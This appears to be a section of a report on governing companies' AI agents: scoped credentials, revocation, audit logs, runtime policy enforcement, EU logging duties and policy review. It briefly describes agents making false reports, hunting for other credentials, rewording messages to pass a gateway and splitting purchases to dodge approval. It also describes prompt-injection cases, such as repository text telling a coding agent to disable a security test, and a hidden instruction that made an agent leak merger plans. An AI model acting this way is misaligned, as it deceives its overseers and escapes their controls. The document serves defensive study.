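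Exchanging tokens also protects the company from the systems its agents connect to. Red Hat (2025) warns that agents typically carry tokens that cover every tool on every server. If an agent's software passes such a token to a compromised server, the attacker can use it to impersonate the agent elsewhere. An attacker who stole a token that only the billing system accepts couldn't use it to read the payroll.

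The design depends on who sets the task's limits. If the agent sets them, a prompt injection could lead it to request €50,000 instead of €500, so Dana or a fixed template should set them. The agent can also make mistakes within its limits, such as crediting the wrong invoice. But a refund token would not let it sign a contract, which is how OpenAI would prevent the subscription renewal described earlier.

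OpenAI's other worked example is a coding agent that a developer asks to fix a bug. The code repository contains text directing the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence against this. Under its design, the agent's permissions for the task allow it to propose a fix but not merge it into the main code, and the repository's rules reject the package and the disabled test. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the change does not reach production.

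### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, because a stopped agent can still have valid credentials and an agent whose credentials have been revoked can still be running.

Suppose the billing agent is refunding 300 customers after a fault, and at 10:00 Dana notices that it is crediting the wrong people. She stops the task, and the model proposes nothing more. But the agent has already passed the rest of its list to another program, along with a credential valid until 10:30. At two credits a minute, that program will issue another 60 before the credential expires.

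If an administrator revokes the billing credential but leaves the agent running, the agent can no longer issue credits. It still has the customers' names and amounts in its input, though, and may use its separate email credential to tell them about refunds they will never receive. It may also keep retrying the refused request, as the accounting agent did with its corrupted record, while the company pays for every model call. Or it may look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

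Revocation may not take effect immediately. Some systems check a credential with the token service each time they receive it, so they reject it as soon as it is revoked. Others check only the signature and expiry time, which is faster, but they accept a revoked credential until it expires, which takes at most five minutes for a five-minute credential. OpenAI tells companies to verify that access they have already issued and work the agent has delegated have stopped.

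The guide also advises revoking no more access than is necessary to contain the problem, so that other work can continue. This is only possible if tasks have separate credentials. If twenty agents share one credential, revoking it stops all twenty, and whoever is on duty may hesitate to do so while the damage continues.

OpenAI also recommends writing down who responds to an incident, how to stop the agent and what must happen before it resumes, then practising the procedure before giving agents broad autonomy. With a written plan, an engineer who gets an alarm at night can already know, for example, who is allowed to take the billing system's agents offline.

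### What a log entry has to contain

OpenAI's minimum list for an audit log covers authorisation, actions, checks and results, and also asks for links to the company's other security records. An entry for Dana's refund might look like this:

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Person | Dana Ruiz, accounts manager |
| | Agent | Billing agent, version 14, runtime 03 |
| | Task | 5520: refund a duplicate charge to customer 3071, up to €500 |
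| What did the agent do? | Action and destination | Create a €420 credit note for invoice 8841 in the billing system |
| Which checks ran? | Rule | Refund rules, version 7 |
| | Checks | Customer matches task; amount within task limit; approval required above €250 |
| | Approval | Omar Haddad, 14:06 |
| | Decision | Allowed, 14:07 |
| What changed? | Result | Credit note 212 created; balance of invoice 8841 went from €420 to €0 |
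| Where is the other evidence? | Related records | Sign-in 7714, gateway request 90117 |

The harness can record what the agent proposed, but the result should come from the billing system rather than the agent, because agents can make false reports, as Ash did.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define a measure of how complete such a log is. They work at Volkswagen's digital-services company and the truck maker Scania. The measure is the share of events for which the log contains every required field:

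Audit completeness = events with all required fields ÷ all events

Suppose the company requires all ten fields in the table, and Dana's entry lacks the approval and the rule. The entry counts as zero, even though it has the other eight fields. If the refund involved five events and the other four entries are complete, audit completeness is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, even though the log contains 48 of the 50 required fields. This strictness makes sense for the approval, because nobody can tell from an entry without the approval whether the company followed its own rule. But a missing link to the sign-in record would lower the score just as much.

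Tripathi and colleagues tested their control software on 1,936 events, including attacks, and compared it with a simpler system that used roles and lists of permitted tools. Audit completeness was 98.6%, against 71.9% for the simpler system. If the measure covered all the events, about 27 entries were incomplete instead of 544. The extra checks raised the median delay per action from 38 to 71 milliseconds, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks, down from 90.7%. The team tested its own design against its own list of required fields, so another company should not expect the same improvement.

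A complete entry can also be wrong. If the log lists Omar as having approved the refund when he did not, the entry still gets a full score. If the company counts events from the log itself, unlogged actions do not lower the score. Comparing the log with the billing system would reveal them. For example, if the system contains 300 credit notes and the log has entries for only 290, ten entries are missing.

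### Whether the log can settle what happened

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five dimensions of auditability, all of which an investigator needs to reach a defensible conclusion.

Action recoverability means the log has enough detail to reconstruct each action. An entry that reads only "billing system called" fails because it omits the amount and the customer. Lifecycle coverage means the log includes retries, refusals, approvals and handovers. Suppose the gateway blocked an email, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. If the log contains only the delivered message, nobody can tell whether the agent reworded it to get past the check.

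Policy checkability means that the log contains the facts needed to decide whether an action broke a rule. Nian and colleagues point out that the answer can be yes, no or "undecidable". If a company requires approval for refunds above €250 but its log has no field for approvals, it cannot tell whether any of those refunds broke the rule. Policy writers therefore need to ask which facts the log must record.

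Responsibility attribution is whether the log links an action to everyone involved, from the person who asked to the program that made the change. Evidence integrity is whether anyone could have altered the log unnoticed. The weakest logs have no protection, while append-only logs prevent people from deleting or reordering entries. In a stronger log, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an entry edited later no longer matches the stored hash. The strongest logs add digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without trusting the company's system. The agents in "Agents of Chaos" could edit all their own files, so a log on such an agent's machine would be poor evidence. Tripathi and colleagues leave tamper-proof storage for future work, so somebody could still alter their nearly complete log.

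Nian and colleagues used a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to estimate how common logging gaps are. The scanning software reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They treat the findings as indirect evidence of logging gaps, reasoning that software that fails basic security checks is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure how many actions the projects failed to log. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence category, and several of the projects began as research code, so the figures are weak evidence about the logs of a company that has built its own gateway.

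The evidence on delay is more direct. Nian and colleagues tested a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and by no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A model call typically takes between one and thirty seconds, so users would not notice the delay. The program blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The tests used a prepared set of attacks, and the delay figures do not include time spent waiting for a person to approve a call.

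The program recorded which agent had made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it, which is difficult to reconstruct afterwards. Nian and colleagues also describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so an investigator can work out which agent wrote what without a log. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only about 22% to 24% in a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed.

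### Uber's gateways for models and tools

Uber built its identity system because it could not trace some agents' work back to a person. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes an engineer who asks an agent about an alarm. That agent passes the question to an investigation agent, which finds that the alarm has the wrong setting. A monitoring agent then proposes a code change to correct it. The proposal carries the monitoring agent's name but does not identify the engineer.

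Under the new system, an agent gets a new token for each handover. The program that hosts the agent first proves its identity with a signed certificate. Uber's token service then checks a registry to confirm that this agent may run there, which prevents one program from posing as another's agent. The service issues a token that lasts a few minutes, works only at the next destination and lists every person and agent involved so far. When the investigation agent asks to use a tool, the token lists the engineer, the first agent and the investigation agent, so Uber can apply rules to the person and the agents together.

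Requests for tools go through Uber's MCP Gateway, which checks the token, decides whether to allow the call and can remove sensitive data. Requests to outside models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, go through a separate AI Gateway, which looks for prompt injection and personal information. Mathew and colleagues do not say whether this gateway also enforces Uber's monthly spending cap.

Obot, which sells its own gateway, adds some details from a talk by Uber staff. Teams using Uber's no-code agent builder choose which tools an agent may use, and can set a tool's parameters in advance so that the model does not fill them in. For example, a team could set a tool's environment to "staging" so that the model could not request production. Uber runs a security scan on changed tools before deploying them. OpenAI recommends a similar review, because an update may allow a read-only connection to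 change data.

AAIF's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, an account of the same talk, reports more than 1,500 active agents a month and over 10,000 internal services. Mathew and colleagues found that 99% of token exchanges took less than 40 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds each, 30 exchanges would add only 1.2 seconds to a task.

Getting every agent to use Uber's identity system was harder than making the system fast. Teams had built several agents before the system existed, and every agent needed to exchange tokens and pass on the list of participants. Uber stopped relying on developers to do this by hand and built a standard software client that does it automatically. In May 2026 it was still moving older agents to the client. The gateway could refuse any request without a complete list, but that would break the agents not yet moved. Uber makes its tool policies mandatory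 only for systems it considers high-risk.

Mathew and colleagues give no figures for refused requests or prevented incidents, so it is hard to judge how much harm the system has averted. Other companies have designed similar systems. *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) explains that MCP gave DoorDash's agents a standard way to call tools but didn't answer important questions about running them in production.

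### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep their agents' logs, but this requirement does not apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change that period. Organisations must also monitor the system and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

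These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the logging duty itself unchanged but set two new start dates. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

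Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts using a recruitment agent in 2027 may therefore have to decide whether a later change of model is significant enough to end the exemption. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

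Many of the agents in these cases would probably fall outside the duty. Luna hired staff and recommended a dismissal, so a similar agent in the EU would probably count as high-risk. An agent that refunds duplicate charges or repairs code usually would not, even though it can do expensive damage. The words "under their control" also matter when a vendor runs the agent, because the customer may never receive the full logs. A company that wants the logs for its own investigations should get them written into its contract.

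### Privacy, storage and reading the log

A detailed log can become another source of leaks. If the company saved everything Jarvis read, the log would contain the medical details and bank account number of Jarvis's owner, and everyone investigating the agent could see them. OpenAI advises companies to keep the references and decisions needed to review an action, and to minimise or redact private content. For Dana's refund, the invoice number is enough, because an investigator with the right permissions can open the invoice in the billing system.

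Leaving out the content makes some failures harder to explain. If a malicious email led the agent to credit the wrong customer, the log entry would show the credit but not the text that caused it. The company could store the agent's full input separately, restrict access to it and delete it sooner. But if the six-month duty applies and the input is part of the automatically generated log, early deletion could breach that duty unless data-protection law requires the deletion. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen treats six months as a baseline for planning how long to keep the data, but companies still need a reason to keep personal data longer.

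Storage is a smaller problem if the log is selective. If each of Uber's 60,000 weekly runs produced 30 entries of two kilobytes, the log would take up 3.6 gigabytes a week, or about 94 gigabytes over six months. Saving the model's complete input at every step would take far more space. In the earlier example of a 50-step run, the model read 2.95 million tokens, or roughly 12 megabytes of text. At 60,000 runs a week, six months of such records would fill about 18 terabytes. Most of that would be repeated text, which companies could avoid storing by saving only what is new at each step.

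Reading the log is more difficult. At thirty entries per run, there would be 1.8 million entries a week, which would take people 2,500 hours to read at five seconds each. If nobody reads the log, it won't prevent problems like the charges that the operator of the DN42 agent discovered on a card bill.

Software can flag log entries that need attention, such as a refund above €250 without an approval or a credential used after its task ended. A person still has to receive the alert and be able to act on it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It asks instead for a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

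A company can also use the log to enforce a control. In the model that Tripathi and colleagues propose, the control software permits an action only if the required evidence is available. Dana's refund would then wait if Omar's approval was missing from the record, even if nobody was monitoring the agent. But a fault in the logging system would stop every agent that depends on it, so a company might reserve this rule for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

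## Turning a written policy into rules that software enforces

A gateway can hold a refund for approval only if an engineer has turned the refund rule into a condition that software can test. Some sentences in a company's policies convert easily and others not at all. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for sorting them. It starts from the international standards for managing AI, which require organisations to assess risks and assign accountability. A company can satisfy such a standard while its agent runs without meaningful controls, because the standard does not specify which actions to block.

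### Sorting the rules for a purchasing agent

Koch's example is an agent that searches catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and writes to vendors. One of the company's rules is that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. After writing down this objective, the company restates it as a list of seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here the purchasing agent (*a*) may create a purchase order (*x*) for a vendor (*r*) only if the vendor is on the approved list (*φ*). The software allows or denies the order (*δ*) and keeps a signed record of the decision (*ε*). The procurement department is responsible for the rule (*o*). Filling in these elements can show what the original sentence left out, such as who maintains the approved list and whether approving a company also approves its subsidiaries.

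The company then judges whether software can enforce the rule while the agent is working. Koch suggests asking whether the company must prevent the harm, whether software can observe the necessary facts before the action, and whether the rule is exact. It also matters how much human judgement the rule needs, how easily people can undo a mistake, and whether a log can show clearly what happened. The vendor rule suits software enforcement by all of these criteria. For example, the proposed order contains the vendor's ID, which software can look up in the list, and money sent to a fraudulent vendor may be hard to recover.

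Next, the company decides whether to limit the agent's access from the start, check its actions as it works, review them afterwards, or combine these. For the vendor rule, Koch limits the agent's directory to approved vendors and has software check the vendor's ID before an order is created. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person. Finally, the company confirms that every control has an owner and produces evidence.

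Koch sorts five requirements in this way:

| Requirement | Suitability for automatic checks | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | Limited vendor directory; ID check before each order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | Approval gate |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs for purchasing | High to medium | Narrow credentials; checks on individual tools |
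| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking; regular audits; human review of exceptions |
| People must be able to trace and replay every change | Medium to high | Logging during the work; storage and replay afterwards |

The ranking rule is the hardest to convert. Suppose the agent ranks three suppliers of office chairs and puts the largest first because it delivers soonest. Software can confirm that the agent used the agreed criteria, but it cannot determine whether delivery time should count so heavily against a small firm. The company could replace "fair" with a quota that software can enforce, such as ranking a small supplier first in at least 20% of cases, but that would be a different rule, and rankings that met it could still be unfair. An auditor can notice unfair rankings by reading a sample, and a person needs to hear suppliers'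 complaints.

Even the €5,000 rule can fail if an agent splits a purchase. An agent that needs €9,000 worth of chairs could place two orders for €4,500 each, and software that checks each order separately will approve both.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a general form for rules that take earlier steps into account. Each policy *j* is a function that software evaluates before the agent's next step:

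π<sub>j</sub>(A, P<sub>i</sub>, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function has four inputs:

- *A* is the agent, including registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- *P<sub>i</sub>* is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed, with their inputs and outputs.
- *s\** is the proposed next step. Its type and input are known, but its result is not.
- *Σ* is the shared state, a record of relevant facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data.

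A rule outputs the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Most practical rules return only 0 (no violation) or 1 (violation). A rule must always give the same output for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

For the chairs, *P<sub>i</sub>* contains the first order and *s\** is the second. The function adds the two orders, gets a total of €9,000, and returns 1 unless the path also contains an approval. If a different agent placed the first order, the function needs *Σ* to find it.

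When several policies apply, the software combines their outputs into one score:

v<sub>i</sub> = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub>(1 − π<sub>j</sub>)

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.5, the score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.6. The company chooses the scores at which the software allows a step, pauses it for a person or blocks it. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. If two policies react to the same feature of an email, the formula counts that risk twice. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, which could block a step that no single policy would have blocked. The paper acknowledges this problem. It also acknowledges that current software uses the scores as rough measures of seriousness because nobody has yet checked them against actual violations.

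Access control is a special case of the policy function. It returns 0 if the agent may take this type of action and 1 if it may not. It uses only *A* and the action's type, ignoring the path, the shared state and the details of the action, so it cannot express the rule about split orders.

A prompt only changes which steps the agent is likely to propose. It returns no verdict on them, so it is not an example of the function. The same is true of an instruction to consult a checker, so the company has to route every action through the checker rather than rely on the agent to do so.

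### Reading a record, then sending an email

Suppose a company lets its support agent read customer records and email outside addresses, for example to ask a courier about prices. To prevent leaks, the company forbids the agent to email an outside address after it has read a customer record in the same task. The table compares checking each action on its own with checking the whole sequence of actions.

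| Steps so far | Proposed step | Single-action check | Whole-path check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Read a customer record | 0, allow | 0, allow |
| None | Email an outside address | 0, allow | 0, allow |
| Emailed an outside address | Read a customer record | 0, allow | 0, allow |
| Read a customer record | Email an outside address | 0, allow | 1, refuse |

The single-action check treats the email the same way whether or not the agent has read a customer record, because it examines only the email. The company could prevent the leak by removing the agent's permission to read records or its permission to send emails, but the agent could then do only half its job. The whole-path check needs very little memory. The software sets a marker when the agent reads a customer record and looks for that marker before the agent sends an email.

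However, this rule would also stop an agent that has read a customer's record from replying to that customer, because the customer's address is outside the company. The company would need an exception for the address in the record.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, software that enforces a rule based on Willison's "lethal trifecta". FORGE refuses to send out anything that depends on both untrusted content and sensitive data. It records which messages and tool results each step could have depended on. So if one agent reads a secret file and another writes an email without receiving anything from the first, the email can go out. But within a single agent's conversation, FORGE assumes that everything the model has received may have influenced its next step.

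### How well the checks worked in tests

Koch and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* support their proposals with argument and examples, but report no experiments. Palumbo and colleagues tested theirs, in one case by asking a GPT-4.1 mini agent to summarise a document containing a hidden instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. When FORGE enforced the rules, the agent never sent them, and it still completed all the legitimate emails. Five trials with a small, old model are not much evidence about current agents, but FORGE blocks the email regardless of how well the model resists the instruction.

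The larger test used AgentDojo, a collection of office, travel and banking tasks, some containing malicious instructions. Adding FORGE cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content, the agent completed only 33.2%. In a much simpler defence, a model chose the tools that each request needed, and the agent could use no others. With that defence, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks. A company that can tolerate a few more successful attacks might reasonably prefer it to FORGE.

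Enforcement can also help an agent finish its work within the rules. In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, agents needed a supervisor's approval before they requested data on medicines. Without enforcement, they made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With enforcement, no unapproved requests went through, and agents that were refused asked for approval and tried again. All the final answers were correct with and without enforcement, but enforcement increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds.

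Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a similar benefit in simulated airline customer service. The airline's tools would cancel a non-refundable booking without raising an error, even though the written policy forbade it. The researchers added four exact checks that compared each proposed change with the booking database. The success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test. In a simulated shop whose tools already blocked forbidden changes, the checks brought no improvement.

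However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also tested checks that run before an agent acts, using tau2-bench, the benchmark that supplied the airline tasks, and found no significant effect. It notes that developers of enforcement systems generally test them on their own benchmarks. The benefit probably depends on how often an agent proposes forbidden actions and whether its tools would refuse them anyway, so a company should measure both before expecting a similar gain.

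Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested rules about repetition using a program that submitted 500 financial requests, each acceptable by itself. A check that looked at each request alone approved all 500, while a check that also considered earlier requests approved two, then sent requests for review and later refused them. This result follows from the limits Fernandez chose, and the same check would also have stopped a legitimate payroll run of 500 salaries.

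Fernandez also tried Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking requests against rules. It could not limit repeated requests by itself, but it limited them correctly when another program supplied the number of earlier requests. A company may therefore be able to keep its existing policy software if another program keeps an accurate count.

### Where enforced rules go wrong

Software enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. The best of the airline checks, which covered cancellations, blocked 161 actions and was right every time. Another, which covered baggage, blocked 42 actions, 40 of them wrongly. Reddy and colleagues could identify the wrong blocks because the benchmark includes correct solutions. A company that counted only blocked actions might have thought both checks were working.

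Translating the policy into code can also introduce mistakes. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes using language models to do this. The enforcement engine accepted every translated statement and gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. But the engine could not check conditions, so it treated conditional permissions as permanent. As a result, 98 of the 715 permissions, or 13.7%, were broader than the policy. For example, "nurses may open a patient's file during their shift" could become "nurses may open a patient's file".

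Automatic translation is still useful for a first draft. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) found that their system's rules closely matched those people had extracted from the same documents. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which describes another such system, warns that generated rules can repeat errors in the policy or add restrictions it does not contain, and advises policy owners to review them. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the document has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the document.

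A correct rule can still block legitimate work if the software lacks the information needed to apply it. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules requiring prior approval or consent for risky actions, such as payments and deletions, to recordings of agents at work. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals because the user gave the agent a task at the start and had no later chance to approve anything, so the rules flagged risky types of action whether or not anything was wrong.

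A narrower rule, which flagged only payments to recipients who did not appear in earlier account data, did better in the banking tasks. False alarms fell from 44% of harmless runs to 24%, though the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but Kekatos and colleagues also found fewer false alarms across 700 runs with other models. At 24%, an agent that does 200 harmless jobs a week would still have 48 held up. The account data must also come from a trusted source, because outsiders can write some of the text that an agent reads.

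Other actions never reach the checkpoint. Suppose a company forbids its coding agent to commit a change before running the tests, and the harness checks each command the agent proposes. If the agent writes and runs a script that includes the commit, the harness checks the command that starts the script but not the commit itself. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the operating system, which handles the commit as a separate event. In the paper's tests, this corrected 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives and slowed agents by 1.9%.

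The operating system can enforce rules only on the company's own computers. It can detect that a program has contacted an accounting service, but it may not be able to tell which invoice the program changed, so the accounting service needs a check too. The agent must also be unable to alter the rules. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the policy software in a part of the machine that the agent cannot modify, and reports that the system prevented a range of attacks in a tool-security benchmark.

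Some conditions, such as whether a supplier's explanation is reasonable, need a model's judgement. According to *SCOPE* (2026), when reasoning models judge the same case for compliance a second time, they change a substantial share of their verdicts. *SCOPE* breaks a policy into small questions that a weak model can answer, then combines the answers in code, which makes the verdicts much more stable. The verdicts can still be consistently wrong if the questions are the wrong ones. *PolicyGuide* describes its model-based checker as an aid and advises against making it the only control on high-stakes actions.

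### The case against policy documents

These difficulties matter for the common argument that written policies are useless for controlling agents. Critics say the documents are vague, address people, and are not connected to the actions they are supposed to govern. In *Static AI Policy Is No Longer Enough*, written for the software company Workday, Scott says that "vague corporate paperwork will not stop an active agent" from sending secret data to the wrong person. Workday benefits if companies replace paperwork with software products, but the criticism does not depend on its motives.

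There is good evidence that written rules leave out details that software needs to enforce them. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects. Software could in principle check 83% of them, and 16% of all the rules required a record of earlier actions. But 73.6% of the checkable rules did not contain enough information to enforce as written. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" does not say which command runs the tests. These rules were for coding agents. A company's purchasing or conduct policy is probably vaguer.

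Public policy has a similar problem. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* compared 21 prominent AI policy instruments with a list of risks. In nearly nine out of ten pairings of an instrument with a risk, the instrument either did not mention the risk or had no operative language about it. This supports the complaint about vagueness, but is not evidence about companies' internal rules.

The second complaint is that policies rely on human judgement, as AWS's security specialists said of engineers' broad permissions. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) makes the same complaint about approval gates and audit logs. It also cites a study of 2,303 files that give agents background and instructions. Only 14.5% of them specified security or governance limits. The others gave agents no such limits to follow, even if the company had them in a handbook.

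The third and most serious complaint is about enforcement. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined restrict use by contract but provide no technical means of enforcing those restrictions. ISACA's *The AI Intervention Layer From AI Proof to Runtime Control* adds that reviewing logs afterwards is no substitute for software that can allow or constrain an action before it happens.

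Vagueness matters less than critics suggest, because even a clearly worded policy does not restrain an agent by itself. "Purchases above €5,000 need approval" is clear, and so was Lemkin's code freeze at Replit. Clear wording does make it easier for an engineer to write the check that enforces the policy.

### What the document still does

A written policy can assign responsibility for choosing the €5,000 threshold, deciding who may approve exceptions and answering for the result. It should also identify who is responsible for the approved-vendor list. If that list contains a fraudulent company, the software will apply its rule correctly and allow the order, and its log will show that the check passed.

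The written policy is also the standard for judging the code. If the software lets nurses open files outside their shifts, an engineer can call this a mistake only because the policy limits access to shifts. If the company kept only the code, the broader access would look intended. This works only if the policy is current and someone compares the code with it.

Some written rules require people to do something, such as telling the security team about a leak, and software that only blocks actions cannot enforce them. The engine in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* does not check whether people or programs have carried out their duties, so an audit has to check compliance with those rules. Software can create a reminder, but a person still has to respond to it.

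A written policy can also cover cases that nobody thought to put into code. Suppose an approved vendor goes bankrupt just before the agent is due to pay it a €4,000 deposit. The vendor is still on the list and the amount is below the threshold, so both checks pass. But if the purchasing policy forbids paying suppliers that are unlikely to deliver, an employee who learns of the bankruptcy has the authority to stop the payment and remove the vendor from the list.

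## Policy review schedules and the pace of change in running agents

Companies often review their policies once a year, but vendors and engineers change agents whenever an update is ready. If a company writes a purchasing policy for an agent in January, by June that agent may run on a newer model, have two more tools and hold six months of its own notes, even though nobody has edited the policy.

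### What changes without an edit to the policy

Switching models can affect an agent's behaviour more than any other change. If a company switched from the best to the worst of the five models in Wu and Gong's office test, its violations would more than triple even though its rules stayed the same. Most upgrades should help, but even a better model may refer different cases to a person than the old one did.

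Vendors also change the software around the model. By August 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a second model now decides whether risky commands may run. If a company's handbook said that engineers approve each command, that was no longer true on any laptop using the new default. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added a deletion delay to its API, which made agents safer without any change to their tokens or instructions.

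A connector, the software that links an agent to another service, can gain abilities through an update. Suppose a support agent uses one to read tickets, and an update adds a function for replying to customers. If the connector's credential already permits replies because the vendor offers only one permission scope, the agent can write to customers from that day, though the policy may still describe the connector as read-only.

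Other changes come from inside the company. An engineer might add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to settle complaints quickly, which could increase refunds. Changes to an agent's memory come with no release note. The AI Village agents saved a charity's polite refusal as an endorsement and repeated it in later emails, and Luna lost track of its handbook. Permissions tend to grow because people request more access when an agent gets stuck and seldom ask to have it removed afterwards.

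### How often companies review their rules

Nobody seems to have measured how often companies review their rules for agents, or who approves changes to them. The 2026 survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys and HfS Research comes closest. Only 16% said their cybersecurity infrastructure could readily handle threats specific to agents, according to Business Standard. That suggests many companies need to improve their defences, but a badly prepared company could still review its policy every month.

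In *Most enterprise AI governance is already out of date*, Sammut (2026) argues that governance which cannot keep up with the technology "isn't governing anything". The title's claim is plausible, since a rule that names the approved model, or assumes a connector can only read, may be wrong within weeks. But this is an opinion piece and its conclusion is too strong, because requiring approval for purchases above €5,000 still makes sense after a model upgrade.

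A researcher could record the date of each company's last policy review, count the changes made to its agents since then, and note who signed off on each change. This would tell us more than asking companies whether they review their policies "regularly".

### The delay in numbers

If an agent changes every two weeks and the company reviews its policy once a year, about 26 changes are made between reviews. The wait for review ranges from almost no time to almost a year, depending on when the change is made, and averages six months. On average, about 13 changes are awaiting review.

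The table compares this with other schedules. It assumes that changes arrive evenly and that each review covers everything since the last one.

| When the company reviews | Changes per review | Average wait | Longest wait | Changes waiting, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Once a year | 26 | 26 weeks | 52 weeks | 13 |
| Once a quarter | 6.5 | 6.5 weeks | 13 weeks | About 3 |
| One week after each change | 1 | 1 week | 1 week | 0.5 |
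| Before each change takes effect | 1 | None | None | None |

The harm done while waiting for a review depends on the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes 500 refunds a week and an update causes it to get another 1% of them wrong, which is five extra mistakes a week. If only a policy review would reveal the fault, the agent would make 130 extra mistakes during an average wait under yearly reviews, about 33 under quarterly reviews and five if the review took place a week after the update. Overpayments are more likely than underpayments to continue until the review, because customers who receive too little will probably complain much sooner, while those who receive too much may never say anything.

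A long list of changes is also harder to review. OpenAI advises companies to test capabilities in combination as well as alone, and 26 changes form 325 pairs. A reviewer who checks each change as it arrives only has to compare it with the current agent, which somebody has already reviewed.

Reviewing every change thoroughly would take a lot of time, so a company would probably sort them first. If sorting takes 15 minutes per change, and six of the 26 changes are significant enough for a four-hour review, the total is 30.5 hours a year, compared with 40 for four ten-hour quarterly reviews. The saving depends on the person sorting the changes noticing the significant ones. They may read "minor improvements" in a connector's release notes and miss the new function for replying to customers.

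Holding each change until somebody has reviewed it keeps agents from running with unreviewed changes, but it delays updates. The delay is not worth it when an update fixes a security hole. A company could install urgent fixes at once and review them the next day, while holding back any new abilities that come with them until those have been reviewed.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has updated its guidance for companies deploying agents more often than many companies review their own policies. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. A company that adopted the January version and reviews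 its policies yearly would not consider either update until January 2027.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance. It advises companies to assess an agent's risks and limit its access before deploying it, make people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and prepare employees to use it responsibly. In a case study on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls instead of prompts where possible. It also recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work.

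Version 1.5 added recommendations on managing change so that small changes don't have outsized effects, especially in complex systems. It also advises companies to monitor how often human reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer who used to reject one proposal in 20 now approves everything within seconds, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading the proposals.

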